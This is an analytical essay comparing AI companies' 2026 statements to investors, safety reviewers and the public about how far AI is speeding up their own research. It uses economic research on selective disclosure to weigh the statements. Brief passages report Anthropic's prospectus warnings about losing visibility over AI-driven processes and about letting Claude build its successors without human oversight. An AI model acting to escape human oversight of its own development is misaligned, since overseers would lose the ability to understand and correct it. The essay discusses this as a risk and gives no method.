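The report was otherwise unusually open. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The praise was conditional on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR's later finding shows that Anthropic had omitted something, though not the worst of it.

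One of these disclosures shows that a model's apparent progress depends on how it is measured. Anthropic described Model 2, an unreleased model it planned to use only internally. On the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic did not bother to give it a full range of general skills. If that is right, an acceleration figure based on the index would miss some of the progress that matters most for Anthropic's own research.

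### System cards and METR's findings in the autumn

Anthropic gave the public more specific numbers in its next system cards. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5× in the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz, and about 1.7× in the card for a Haiku model, one of its small models.

Anthropic told the public in August that the acceleration was at most 2, and in September that it was at least 1.5. An acceleration of 1.97 fits both statements, so these numbers do not show that the pace changed after the summer.

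They also seem to have made little impression on people who follow the subject closely. METR's November findings surprised many people, including METR's own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was surprised by that reaction. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year. Anthropic had published its estimate of at least 1.5× six weeks earlier.

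METR had far more information than the system cards provide. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic showed it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and forecasts for a future model, and let it interview staff. METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what caused the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The cause matters because Anthropic's threshold includes an attribution condition.

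The public could read METR's central estimate, a doubled pace on well-specified tasks, but Anthropic had redacted much of the support for it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and publishing them could help other laboratories speed up.

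Some of METR's qualifications did not reach general readers. In its summary, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and changes the baseline, which for METR was the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025.

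### Acceleration as a business plan

Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 presents AI-driven research both as a strategy and as a risk.

The commentator Mowshowitz paraphrases the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not "close the loop". By this account, the company's business plan depends on the same process that, if the AI-driven speed-up is large enough, is a reason for stronger safeguards under its safety policy. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic greatly downplays the danger in the filing because it wants to sound like a normal company.

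Anthropic's position on slowing down was more consistent. According to Brinsa, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies in September to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will not slow down alone. It accepts outside evaluators working inside the company, but wants any other measures to apply across the industry. Amodei also addressed the whole industry, so his appeal is consistent with what Anthropic tells investors, though an investor and a worried member of the public might each hear what they hoped to hear.

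The warnings appear in the risk factors section, where a company lists what could harm its business. According to Huxiu, six of the nine clauses on safety concern AI itself, and these six cover weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement.

Investors also received a productivity figure that would be of little use to a safety reviewer. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. A surge in customers would produce that increase even if the company's research were no faster.

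### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic rewrote its warning about acceleration twice in 15 days. In the original filing of October 26, it told investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. The warning concerned the company's ability to monitor itself and included no estimate of how fast its development was moving.

In the first amendment, a week later, Anthropic admitted that this had already happened. It also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but said it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

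DoNews' *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (2026), an account of the amendment by a Chinese technology site, adds that Anthropic based this on internal estimates and its expectations of future models. The company also disclosed that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering policy changes to preserve human control. This was an important limit for any investor who had taken "closing the loop" to mean removing people from the research.

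In the second amendment, on November 10, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. It removed the sentence about not having designated any model but kept the admission about the earlier failure. It also said that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

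Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors that as the company used Claude to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could become hard for any group of people to understand and control. This is a serious safety concern, so the prospectus was not simply a more optimistic version of the safety reports, even though it was written to sell shares.

### The system card of November 9

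Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated the day before the second amendment. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also said the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers, which is the other way to meet the threshold.

Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the system card is about one model and Anthropic's statement to investors is about where it expects its research to go. Removing the sentence about current models from the prospectus does not imply that Anthropic had changed its mind about Mythos 5.2, because the company said it based its decision on future models.

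A reader would still have concluded from the system card that Anthropic had probably not reached its threshold, and from the prospectus a day later that it had. Anthropic wrote in the card that it planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration, but it did not include the determination it was about to give investors.

Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August risk report. Anyone who followed the company's safety publications but not its financial filings would have missed one of the most important decisions it had made under its policy.

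Investors received the decision without the forecasts supporting it. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating. Its evaluators had therefore seen some of the forecasts, but could not publish them or say whether they justified the decision.

### Google's two statements

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and organisational investment.

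By contrast, in an interview published on November 29, senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Google's two statements are harder to reconcile than Anthropic's of November 9 and 10, because both of Google's are about recent progress and its causes. Both could still be true. The interview appeared at least four weeks after the October statement and may refer to newer models. The gains may also be in how often Google releases models, which can increase without capabilities improving any faster per year.

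AI can also be a major factor in progress that has not sped up. Suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, so without AI the index would have risen at only half its old rate. If AI makes up the difference, the index rises as steadily as before. Google could then truthfully report no speed-up over its historical pace, and Kavukcuoglu could truthfully credit AI with half of the progress. A company in this position would be progressing at twice the pace expected without AI, which is only one of the two baselines in Anthropic's threshold.

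But if Kavukcuoglu meant Gemini 4 Argon, there is a real conflict, because Google had given other reasons for that model's unusually high score.

Google made one statement in a safety context and Kavukcuoglu made the other in a press interview, so neither shows whether Google tells investors something different. Checking this would require a statement about acceleration from Alphabet, Google's parent company, to its shareholders, ideally using the same capability index.

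### OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division

Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the signatories of a joint statement on automated AI research, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted. The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

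The statement contains a forecast about automation but no measure of how much AI has sped up research so far. It came from individuals, not the companies that employ them. It therefore can't be used as an OpenAI disclosure in a comparison like the one between Anthropic's prospectus and its system card.

OpenAI's investors had no public prospectus in October either. According to Huxiu, several American AI companies were racing to go public, and Anthropic was the first of them to publish a prospectus.

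It is unclear who would provide a safety account to compare with what SpaceX's AI division, formerly the company xAI, tells investors. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety.

Neither company has made comparable statements to investors and to safety reviewers about the same acceleration. The absence of a contradiction is therefore not evidence that either company has been consistent.

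### The statements side by side

| Company and date (2026) | Document | Audience | Measure | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Risk report | Public | Whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate research | Not close; risk very low |
| Anthropic, April | Mythos Preview system card | Public | Acceleration due to AI | "Well short of" a sustained doubling |
| Anthropic, June | *When AI builds itself* | Public | Share of merged code written by Claude | More than 80% |
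| Anthropic, August | Risk report, public version | Public | Acceleration due to AI | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic, August | Risk report, private version | METR | Acceleration due to AI | Just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| Anthropic, late September | Opus 5.5 system card | Public | Speed-up | At least 1.5× |
| Anthropic, autumn | Haiku system card | Public | Speed-up | About 1.7× |
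| Anthropic, October 26 | Prospectus | Investors | Ability to notice acceleration | Might not notice until afterwards |
| Anthropic, November 2 | First amendment | Investors | Ability to notice; safety threshold | Had failed to notice before; "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| Anthropic, November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | Public | Whether this model meets the threshold | Not met, but uncertain |
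| Anthropic, November 10 | Second amendment | Investors | Safety threshold, based on expectations | Met |
| Google, October | Safety statement | Public | Internal capability index | No significant speed-up |
| Google, November 29 | Interview with Kavukcuoglu | Public | None given | Self-improvement a major factor in recent gains |

### Which differences are established

The clearest difference is between the two versions of Anthropic's August report, because the company, date and evidence were the same. The version given to the reviewer made a higher claim than the public version. The accounts of the February survey differed in the same direction but much less, with the public summary slightly more reassuring than the answers Anthropic described to METR.

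On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. It left this statement out of its system card, a safety document dated one day earlier, which made a weaker and less consequential claim. The two claims had different subjects, so they do not establish that Anthropic gave different answers to the same question.

Before November 10, Anthropic made a weaker claim to investors than to METR or the public. Its October 26 warning to investors contained no estimate, although it had already told METR that its speed-up might have exceeded 2× and told the public that it was at least 1.5×. On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 5, METR, which had seen the private figures, said it was plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold in July.

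A Google executive claimed greater R&D acceleration in an interview than the company did in its safety statement, but both claims were public and neither was addressed to investors.

Anyone can read a prospectus or a system card, so a careful investor could have put Anthropic's public statements together. The 1.97 figure was not available to investors until METR published its review.

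## Why one company gives different audiences different figures

A company may tell investors and safety reviewers different things because each group rewards a different answer. It may also be answering different questions honestly. Economists have worked out when an audience's rewards should distort what a company says. Researchers have looked for this distortion in trade disputes, banking, oil and medicine, where the records are much better than for AI.

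### A speaker with two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a speaker who knows a fact that two audiences do not. Each audience acts on what it believes, and the speaker cares about both actions. The talk is "cheap" because it carries no direct penalty or reward, binds nobody and cannot be checked by the listeners. Listeners who understand the speaker's motives will therefore believe a claim only if the speaker would not gain by making it falsely.

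In private, the speaker has to consider only how one audience will react. In public, both audiences hear the same claim, so the speaker adds the two reactions together. There are five possible outcomes:

- Full communication: the speaker has no reason to lie to either audience, so both can believe what they hear in private or in public.
- No communication: the speaker's incentives to lie are so strong that nobody can believe the claims anywhere.
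- One-sided discipline: only one audience could believe the speaker in private, but its presence keeps the speaker honest towards the other in public.
- Mutual discipline: neither audience could believe the speaker in private, but both can in public. A firm wants a rating agency to think its profits are high and a trade union to think they are low. In front of both, the two temptations can cancel.
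- Subversion: one audience could believe the speaker in private, but the other's presence makes a public statement worthless. People may write less honest letters of recommendation if they know the subject will read them.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company knows whether its research is fast or slow. If investors believe it is fast, they pay more for the shares, which is worth 10 to the company. If safety reviewers believe it is fast, they insist on safeguards that cost 6.

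If the company talks to each group privately and both believe it, it tells investors "fast" and reviewers "slow" and gets the full 10, whatever the truth is. If it must make a single public statement, it always says "fast", because that yields 10 − 6 = 4 and "slow" yields 0. A slow company would say the same, so nobody learns anything from the statement. Audiences who understand these incentives would ignore the private messages too, so this is a case of no communication.

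If a false "fast" also carries a penalty of 5, a slow company that claims to be fast gets 10 − 6 − 5 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets for telling the truth. A fast company still gets 4 for saying it is fast. Both companies now tell the truth in public, so the audiences can believe them.

Any penalty above 4 would have worked, because reviewers would respond to a false public claim by requiring safeguards, which offset part of the gain from lying. If the company were talking only to investors, nothing would offset that gain, and the penalty would have to be above 10. The penalty of 5 is an average over all lies, including those nobody catches, so if investigators catch one false claim in five, the fine must be 25.

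The result depends heavily on the numbers. If safeguards cost 12, the company always says "slow", so a penalty for a false "fast" has no effect. A fast company would tell the truth only if the penalty for a false "slow" were more than 2. If instead a slow company gains only 3 by claiming to be fast, because investors soon notice its disappointing products, lying in public would leave it 3 worse off. Mutual discipline then keeps it honest without any penalty.

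The company may also do best by saying nothing. If investors assume the company is fast until they hear otherwise, and reviewers act only after it says "fast", it gets the full 10 by staying silent. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who keeps both by not telling either of them who will get it.

People in laboratory experiments behave broadly as such models predict. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that speakers passed on more information in games where the theory allows honest communication, and that adding a second audience changed what speakers told the first.

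AI companies do not fit the model perfectly. Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, but an AI company deals with the same reviewers repeatedly. Reviewers with access to internal data can also check some of what the company tells them. And some statements have direct consequences, whether or not anyone believes them. Farrell and Gibbons give an example from the 1970s, when inflation was high and American companies could lower their taxes by switching to an inventory method that reduced their reported profits. Many were reluctant, perhaps because they wanted to show the stock market high profits. But a company's tax bill depends directly on the profit it reports, so its report is not cheap talk. Anthropic's acceleration threshold works in a similar way, since the company's own finding that it has met the threshold commits it to new safeguards.

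### Keeping information from rivals

A company may stay silent even when it has nothing embarrassing to hide, although the simplest theory predicts otherwise. Suppose buyers know only that a company's research is worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. If disclosure is free and truthful, a company whose research is worth 90 will disclose that value so that buyers don't assume it is average. Buyers then conclude that the silent companies are worth less, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst.

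Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this process stops early if disclosure helps competitors. In his model, as Zhu explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015), disclosure reduces the company's value by a fixed amount, so a manager discloses only if the news is good enough. If the cost in the example above is 10, companies worth less than 20 stay silent. Buyers value the silent companies at 10, their average, and a company worth exactly 20 would also be left with 10 if it disclosed. If the cost is 30, companies worth less than 60 stay silent.

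When a company discloses nothing, investors can't tell whether its news is bad or just not good enough to outweigh the drawbacks of sharing it. The greater those drawbacks, the more companies with decent news stay silent, and the less anyone can infer from silence.

Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose release lowers the present value of the company's cash flows. An AI company's training methods clearly qualify. It's less clear whether the ratio by which its research has sped up does, because a rival can't copy a ratio. But the rival might learn from it which investments are paying off, or decide to race. Verrecchia's assumption that disclosure has a fixed cost may also be unrealistic here. The company with the fastest research probably has the most to lose by explaining how it achieved that speed, so it could have reason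 to hide its best news.

### Political costs

In *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, Watts and Zimmerman (1978) asked why managers support or oppose changes to accounting rules. One reason they gave was political costs, the losses a company suffers when governments or the public turn against it. High profits attract taxes and regulation, especially for large and visible companies, so they predicted that large companies would favour rules that made their profits look smaller. They tested this prediction on companies' letters to the US accounting standards board about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation, and the results were consistent with it.

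A later study, *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals*, found the same tendency in company accounts. Companies reported lower discretionary accruals, the part of profit that depends on managers' judgement, in years when they were under antitrust investigation. A matched group of companies not under investigation showed no such change.

Managers give a different account of their motives. When Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed them for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004), they found strong support for protecting the share price as a reason to manage earnings, but only modest support for avoiding political costs. Managers may be reluctant to admit that they adjust their accounts to avoid regulators.

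Rapid acceleration could hurt an AI company politically, as high profits do, so the theory predicts that the company will play down its speed to governments and the public. Some critics suspect that companies play it up instead. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft filing for a share sale, it published its essay about AI-driven research, which included the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the old charge of "doom marketing", that Anthropic advertises its products by calling them dangerously good. If the critics are right, a warning can please investors too, and the company has less reason to tell its audiences different things.

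### Liability for a prospectus

A company faces heavier legal penalties for a misleading prospectus than for almost anything else it publishes. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove intent to mislead, and the company has very few defences. Its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a strong reason to have lawyers question every claim. Buyers can recover up to the offering price, so the theoretical maximum for Anthropic's offering is the $81.3 billion it raised.

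A system card or an interview carries less legal risk. Investors can sue over a false statement in either under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, but they must show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The fine is at most $1 million per violation.

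Predicting that AI will double the pace of research is legally riskier in a company's first prospectus than on an earnings call a year later. In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbor" that protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they add meaningful warnings. The safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings. Courts may still decide that specific warnings made a forecast harmless, but a company can't count on that.

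Section 11 also penalizes errors in both directions. If a company overstates its acceleration, buyers can say they paid for progress that did not exist. If it understates the acceleration, they can say nobody warned them about the safeguards, regulation or loss of control that might follow. The penalty in the worked example applied only to a false "fast". When both errors are penalized, the safest course is to describe the danger broadly and give no figure.

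The resulting lists of risks can be strange to read. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how Anthropic's lawyers would present the possible end of civilisation as a risk factor, and included an attempt at drafting it.

Even a broad warning can mislead if the event it describes has already happened. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed investors to sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 because the companies had described risks to user data as hypothetical after the data had been exposed or misused. This probably helps explain why Anthropic, a week after filing its prospectus, added that it had already failed once to notice an acceleration in time.

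Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold is an opinion about the future. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. Anthropic told investors that it had relied on expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones, which is the kind of explanation the ruling encourages.

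The SEC has also brought cases over false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misrepresented how they used AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about an AI system for drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help, but it imposed no fine. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that contractors had done the work by hand.

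These disputes were about whether the AI did the job at all, which a court could settle by looking at who took the orders. A court would have much more trouble judging a company that reported an acceleration of 2 when its reviewers preferred 1.4, because no rule defines the correct figure.

### When the incentive changes, do the figures follow?

To show that incentives affect a company's figures, researchers need to see the figures change with the incentive while the underlying business stays the same. *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) used American trade law to look for this effect. Companies seeking protection from imports had to persuade a federal commission that foreign competition was hurting them, and low profits helped their case.

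Jones studied 23 companies in five industries, separating their profits into cash and accruals. Accruals are accounting entries, such as depreciation and expected bad debts, that change profit without cash changing hands. A regression on each company's earlier years predicts its normal accruals from the change in its revenue and the size of its plant and equipment. The difference between actual and predicted accruals is an estimate of how much managers' discretion changed profit. Jones found that this discretion lowered profits in the year the commission completed its investigation.

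The study's result is uncertain because it covered so few companies and its estimate depends on the regression being right. Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017) found the same behaviour among European companies that complained about unfairly cheap imports, in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*. It was stronger where accounting data directly affected the size of the tariff, and weaker where many companies shared the benefit and each could leave the effort to the others.

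Michael Welker described preliminary results in QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. Unexplained accruals raised profits by about 1% of assets in the baseline years and lowered them by about 1% in the years of supposed injury, making profits appear to fall by about 2% of assets. Officials review a tariff five years later to see if it is helping. The incentive then reverses, and companies managed their profits up.

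The European study also tested the two-audience theory directly. Companies that were raising money from investors at the time of the complaint still lowered their reported profits, but by less, because they had to show the same accounts to trade officials, who rewarded weakness, and to investors, who rewarded strength.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compares the risk that large banks reported to regulators with their later losses. Under international rules, each bank uses its own model to estimate a loss that its trading desks should exceed on only one day in 100. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank must hold. If losses exceed the estimate too often, the capital requirement rises, but only later.

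Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations of banks in the US, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 excess losses in a quarter of 63 trading days, and the banks averaged 0.54. But a bank whose equity capital had fallen by one standard deviation had 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter. Banks seem to have underestimated risk most when capital was hardest for them to raise.

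A bad model could produce the same pattern. A bank that failed to foresee the financial crisis might have lost capital and then kept underestimating its losses without intending to deceive. To test this, the study used a rule that puts banks under closer scrutiny after their fifth excess loss in a year. Another excess loss would have more serious consequences for a bank just below that threshold than for one just above it. Banks just above it had almost five times as many excess losses in the following quarter as those just below. This suggests the underestimation was deliberate, provided the quality of banks' models does not also drop suddenly at the fifth excess loss.

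*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) comes closer to comparing two reports of the same fact. Several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the loan's risk. Among banks sharing a loan, those with less capital reported lower risk.

No one can check a company's figures for AI acceleration against a daily record of losses. The nearest equivalent is a forecast that later models prove wrong. Anthropic has admitted one such miss, when it failed to notice an acceleration in time, but a single miss can't show whether a company tends to err in its own favour.

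### Two definitions of oil in the ground

In 2014 Bloomberg compared the figures 73 American shale drillers reported to the SEC with those they presented to investors. Sixty-two had given investors higher figures, on average 6.6 times as high. Rice Energy reported 100 million barrels to the SEC and 2.7 billion to investors.

The figures measured different things. The SEC requires "proved reserves", oil and gas that a company is reasonably certain to extract from existing wells or from wells it will drill within five years. In presentations, drillers gave their "resource potential", which has no standard definition. Some drillers included wells that would lose money and prospects with less than a 10% chance of success. Investing Daily's *A Needless Alarm Over Oil Reserves* argued that there was no real discrepancy because of this difference, and noted that the 1995 safe harbor covers such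 presentations. Pioneer's chief executive said that shareholders understood the difference.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. The drillers could also have given the SEC their less certain "probable" and "possible" reserves, but only three did. Companies rarely explained in their presentations how they had calculated their figures. The resource potential Pioneer gave investors rose by 2 billion barrels a year for five years, while the proved reserves it gave the SEC fell. Its chief executive also gave senators the larger figure while asking them to lift the ban on oil exports. One driller, Cimarex, gave investors and the SEC the same number.

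Regulators showed little interest in the gap. The SEC does not supervise the presentations, and it sent fewer queries about the filings. According to BloombergQuint's *Culture of Inflating Oil Reserves Helped Stoke U.S. Shale Boom*, the agency wrote six letters to producers about their reserves in 2014 and only two in a later three-year period.

Acceleration claims are more like the shale figures than like the banks' estimates, because one laboratory can have both a large rise in code output and a modest overall acceleration. A reader who sees only one figure may mistake it for the other.

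### Complete and selected trial results

Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all the trials they run to win approval for a drug. Doctors mostly see what appears in journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the results the FDA received with what journals published for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

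The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and only three were published as the FDA saw them. Of the 51 trials doctors could read, 48 (94%) seemed positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs' effect look 32% larger, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

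This result came mostly from choosing which findings to publish, and it required no invented data. Companies may not have made all of those choices, since researchers and journal editors also prefer positive findings.

The problem later shrank. In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Researchers had reported 47% of the negative trials transparently, compared with 11% of the older ones, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standardised scale. In between, medical journals and Congress had begun requiring researchers to register trials and report results. The study can't show that these rules caused the improvement, and the newer trials were also about three times as large.

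The AI counterpart of the FDA file is an unredacted risk report, which outsiders can use to find what the company left out of the public version.

### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations could account for the differences in AI companies' statements, and more than one may be true of the same statement. They do make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The company pleases each audience | Investors hear higher figures than safety reviewers do, even about the same evidence |
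| It fears political costs | The public and governments hear lower figures than reviewers who are bound to secrecy |
| It fears lawsuits over its prospectus | The prospectus has broad warnings and few numbers, and the company corrects warnings that have come true |
| It protects trade secrets | The public gets fewer details than reviewers, but the same conclusions |
| The statements have different dates | They agree once readers allow for what happened in between |
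| One is about a model, the other about the company | Statements on the same subject agree |
| One is about observed progress, the other about expected progress | Later measurements bear out the forecasts |
| The evidence is uncertain | All audiences get the same range, and mistakes fall on both sides |

### Anthropic's two August reports

The clearest test is to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic admitted only in the private version that the acceleration might have exceeded 2x. Both versions cover the same past progress, so differences in date or subject, or between observed and expected progress, can't explain the omission.

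Uncertainty can't explain it either. Anthropic really was unsure, but uncertainty is a reason to give everyone the same range.

Trade secrecy explains why Anthropic withheld data better than it explains why Anthropic left out its uncertainty. Admitting that the true figure might be above 2 would not have revealed a method that rivals could copy. Anthropic could also have redacted the 1.97 figure from METR's review in November, but it did not. The figure may have been more sensitive in August, since disclosure usually does less harm as time passes, but Anthropic was already willing then to tell rivals that its acceleration was below 2.

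The political-cost explanation correctly predicts that the public would get the more reassuring version. The threshold is another reason to expect this, because a company that says it hasn't crossed the threshold avoids committing itself to expensive safeguards. This looks like what Farrell and Gibbons call subversion, because Anthropic could be frank with METR, which had data to check its claims against, but had reasons to be less frank in public. If so, a rule that made every private exchange public might lead companies to tell their reviewers less.

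Deliberate concealment would have made little sense, however, because Anthropic could expect it only to delay the news. The company gave the full report to an evaluator that was going to publish a review, and at least 200 of its own employees could compare the versions. An editor cutting a qualification to shorten the summary would have produced the same text.

One way to tell carelessness from strategy is to check whether the errors mostly go in one direction. The public account of the February staff survey was also more reassuring than the answers behind it. If honest mistakes are equally likely to reassure and to alarm, two mistakes will both be reassuring a quarter of the time, so these two are only weak evidence of a tendency. Five mistakes would all be reassuring by chance only about 3% of the time.

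### What investors heard

Before November 10, Anthropic gave METR and the public estimates of its acceleration but put none in the prospectus. That is the reverse of what we would expect if Anthropic told investors "fast" and reviewers "slow". Anthropic did enthusiastically present AI-driven research to investors as central to its business, but it gave them no number that a buyer could later use in court.

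Fear of lawsuits explains this pattern better, because it accounts for both the broad warning on October 26 and the correction a week later. The pattern could also be innocent, since the risk section of a prospectus is meant to list what could go wrong, and nobody expects it to report research measurements.

It is harder to tell what prompted the November 10 statement. Anthropic may have finished an assessment that it had described on November 2 as close to a result. But METR had published its review on November 5, and if the prospectus had still not mentioned the threshold after that, unhappy buyers would have had an obvious complaint. METR's access ended on October 29, so at least some of Anthropic's forecasts existed before the first amendment. That makes it slightly less likely that new evidence arrived between the two amendments, although a formal decision can take longer than the forecasts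 it relies on.

### One model, a whole company and a forecast

The innocent explanations account much better for the difference between the system card of November 9, which covered one model, and the prospectus of November 10, which covered the company's expected progress. If the two documents differ because their subjects differ, they should agree wherever they overlap. They do, since Anthropic did not claim in either that a current model had met the threshold.

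Legal penalties could explain why Anthropic told only investors that it had met the threshold, which the difference in subject does not. Leaving an important fact out of a prospectus can cost a company billions, while leaving it out of a system card usually carries no penalty. Both statements can be entirely honest even if the company chose where to publish them based on the penalties.

Different dates and measures also account for most of the difference between Anthropic's April and August statements. In April, Anthropic said that acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a doubling. Zinner reports that in August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had become a key factor in the faster trend since then. A company can raise its estimate of AI's contribution by changing its view of the cause, even if it measures no change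 in overall speed. Outsiders haven't seen the evidence, so they can't check whether it justified the change of view.

Some of the remaining predictions will become testable. If Anthropic's forecasts were sound, the models it releases over the next year or so should show the doubled pace it told investors to expect. Now that Anthropic is listed, forecasts it makes outside the offering can qualify for the safe harbor, so if liability kept the figures out of its prospectus, its earnings calls should contain more specific and optimistic claims about acceleration than the prospectus did, while its risk reports stay as cautious as before.

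## How companies choose flattering earnings measures

Earnings reports are the best-documented case of companies choosing how to measure their performance. A US company that publishes an adjusted profit must also publish the standard figure, so researchers can compare the two across thousands of companies. A company reporting how much AI has sped up its research makes many of the same choices.

### From an operating loss to an adjusted profit

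A company produces an adjusted profit figure in four steps. First, it picks a GAAP figure to start from, such as operating income. Second, it adds back the costs it considers unrepresentative. Third, it names the result. GAAP does not define "adjusted operating income", so two companies can use that name for figures they calculate differently. Finally, it decides where to report the new figure, often putting it in the headline of the press release and the GAAP figure further down.

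For the first half of 2026, Anthropic added back $2.311 billion of costs, which turned its operating loss of $693 million into an adjusted profit of $1.618 billion, about 10% of revenue. Sacra lists two exclusions, share-based pay and non-cash donations.

The quarterly results show how much the additions matter. The adjusted quarterly figures are approximate because they come from multiplying revenue by Sacra's rounded margins for the second and third quarters.

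| 2026 | Revenue | GAAP operating profit | Costs added back | Adjusted operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn | $1.1bn | −$0.6bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $1.0bn | $1.2bn | $2.2bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | $3.1bn | $2.5bn |

In the third quarter, $2.0 billion of the additions came from Anthropic's donation-matching programme, according to the amended prospectus, as quoted by Rijo. If Sacra's list is complete, the remaining $1.1 billion must be mostly share-based pay.

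The adjustments turned a loss into a profit in the third quarter, but not in the first two. In August, Fortune reported that Anthropic was telling prospective investors its adjusted operating income for the second quarter was positive. The prospectus later showed a GAAP operating profit for that quarter too.

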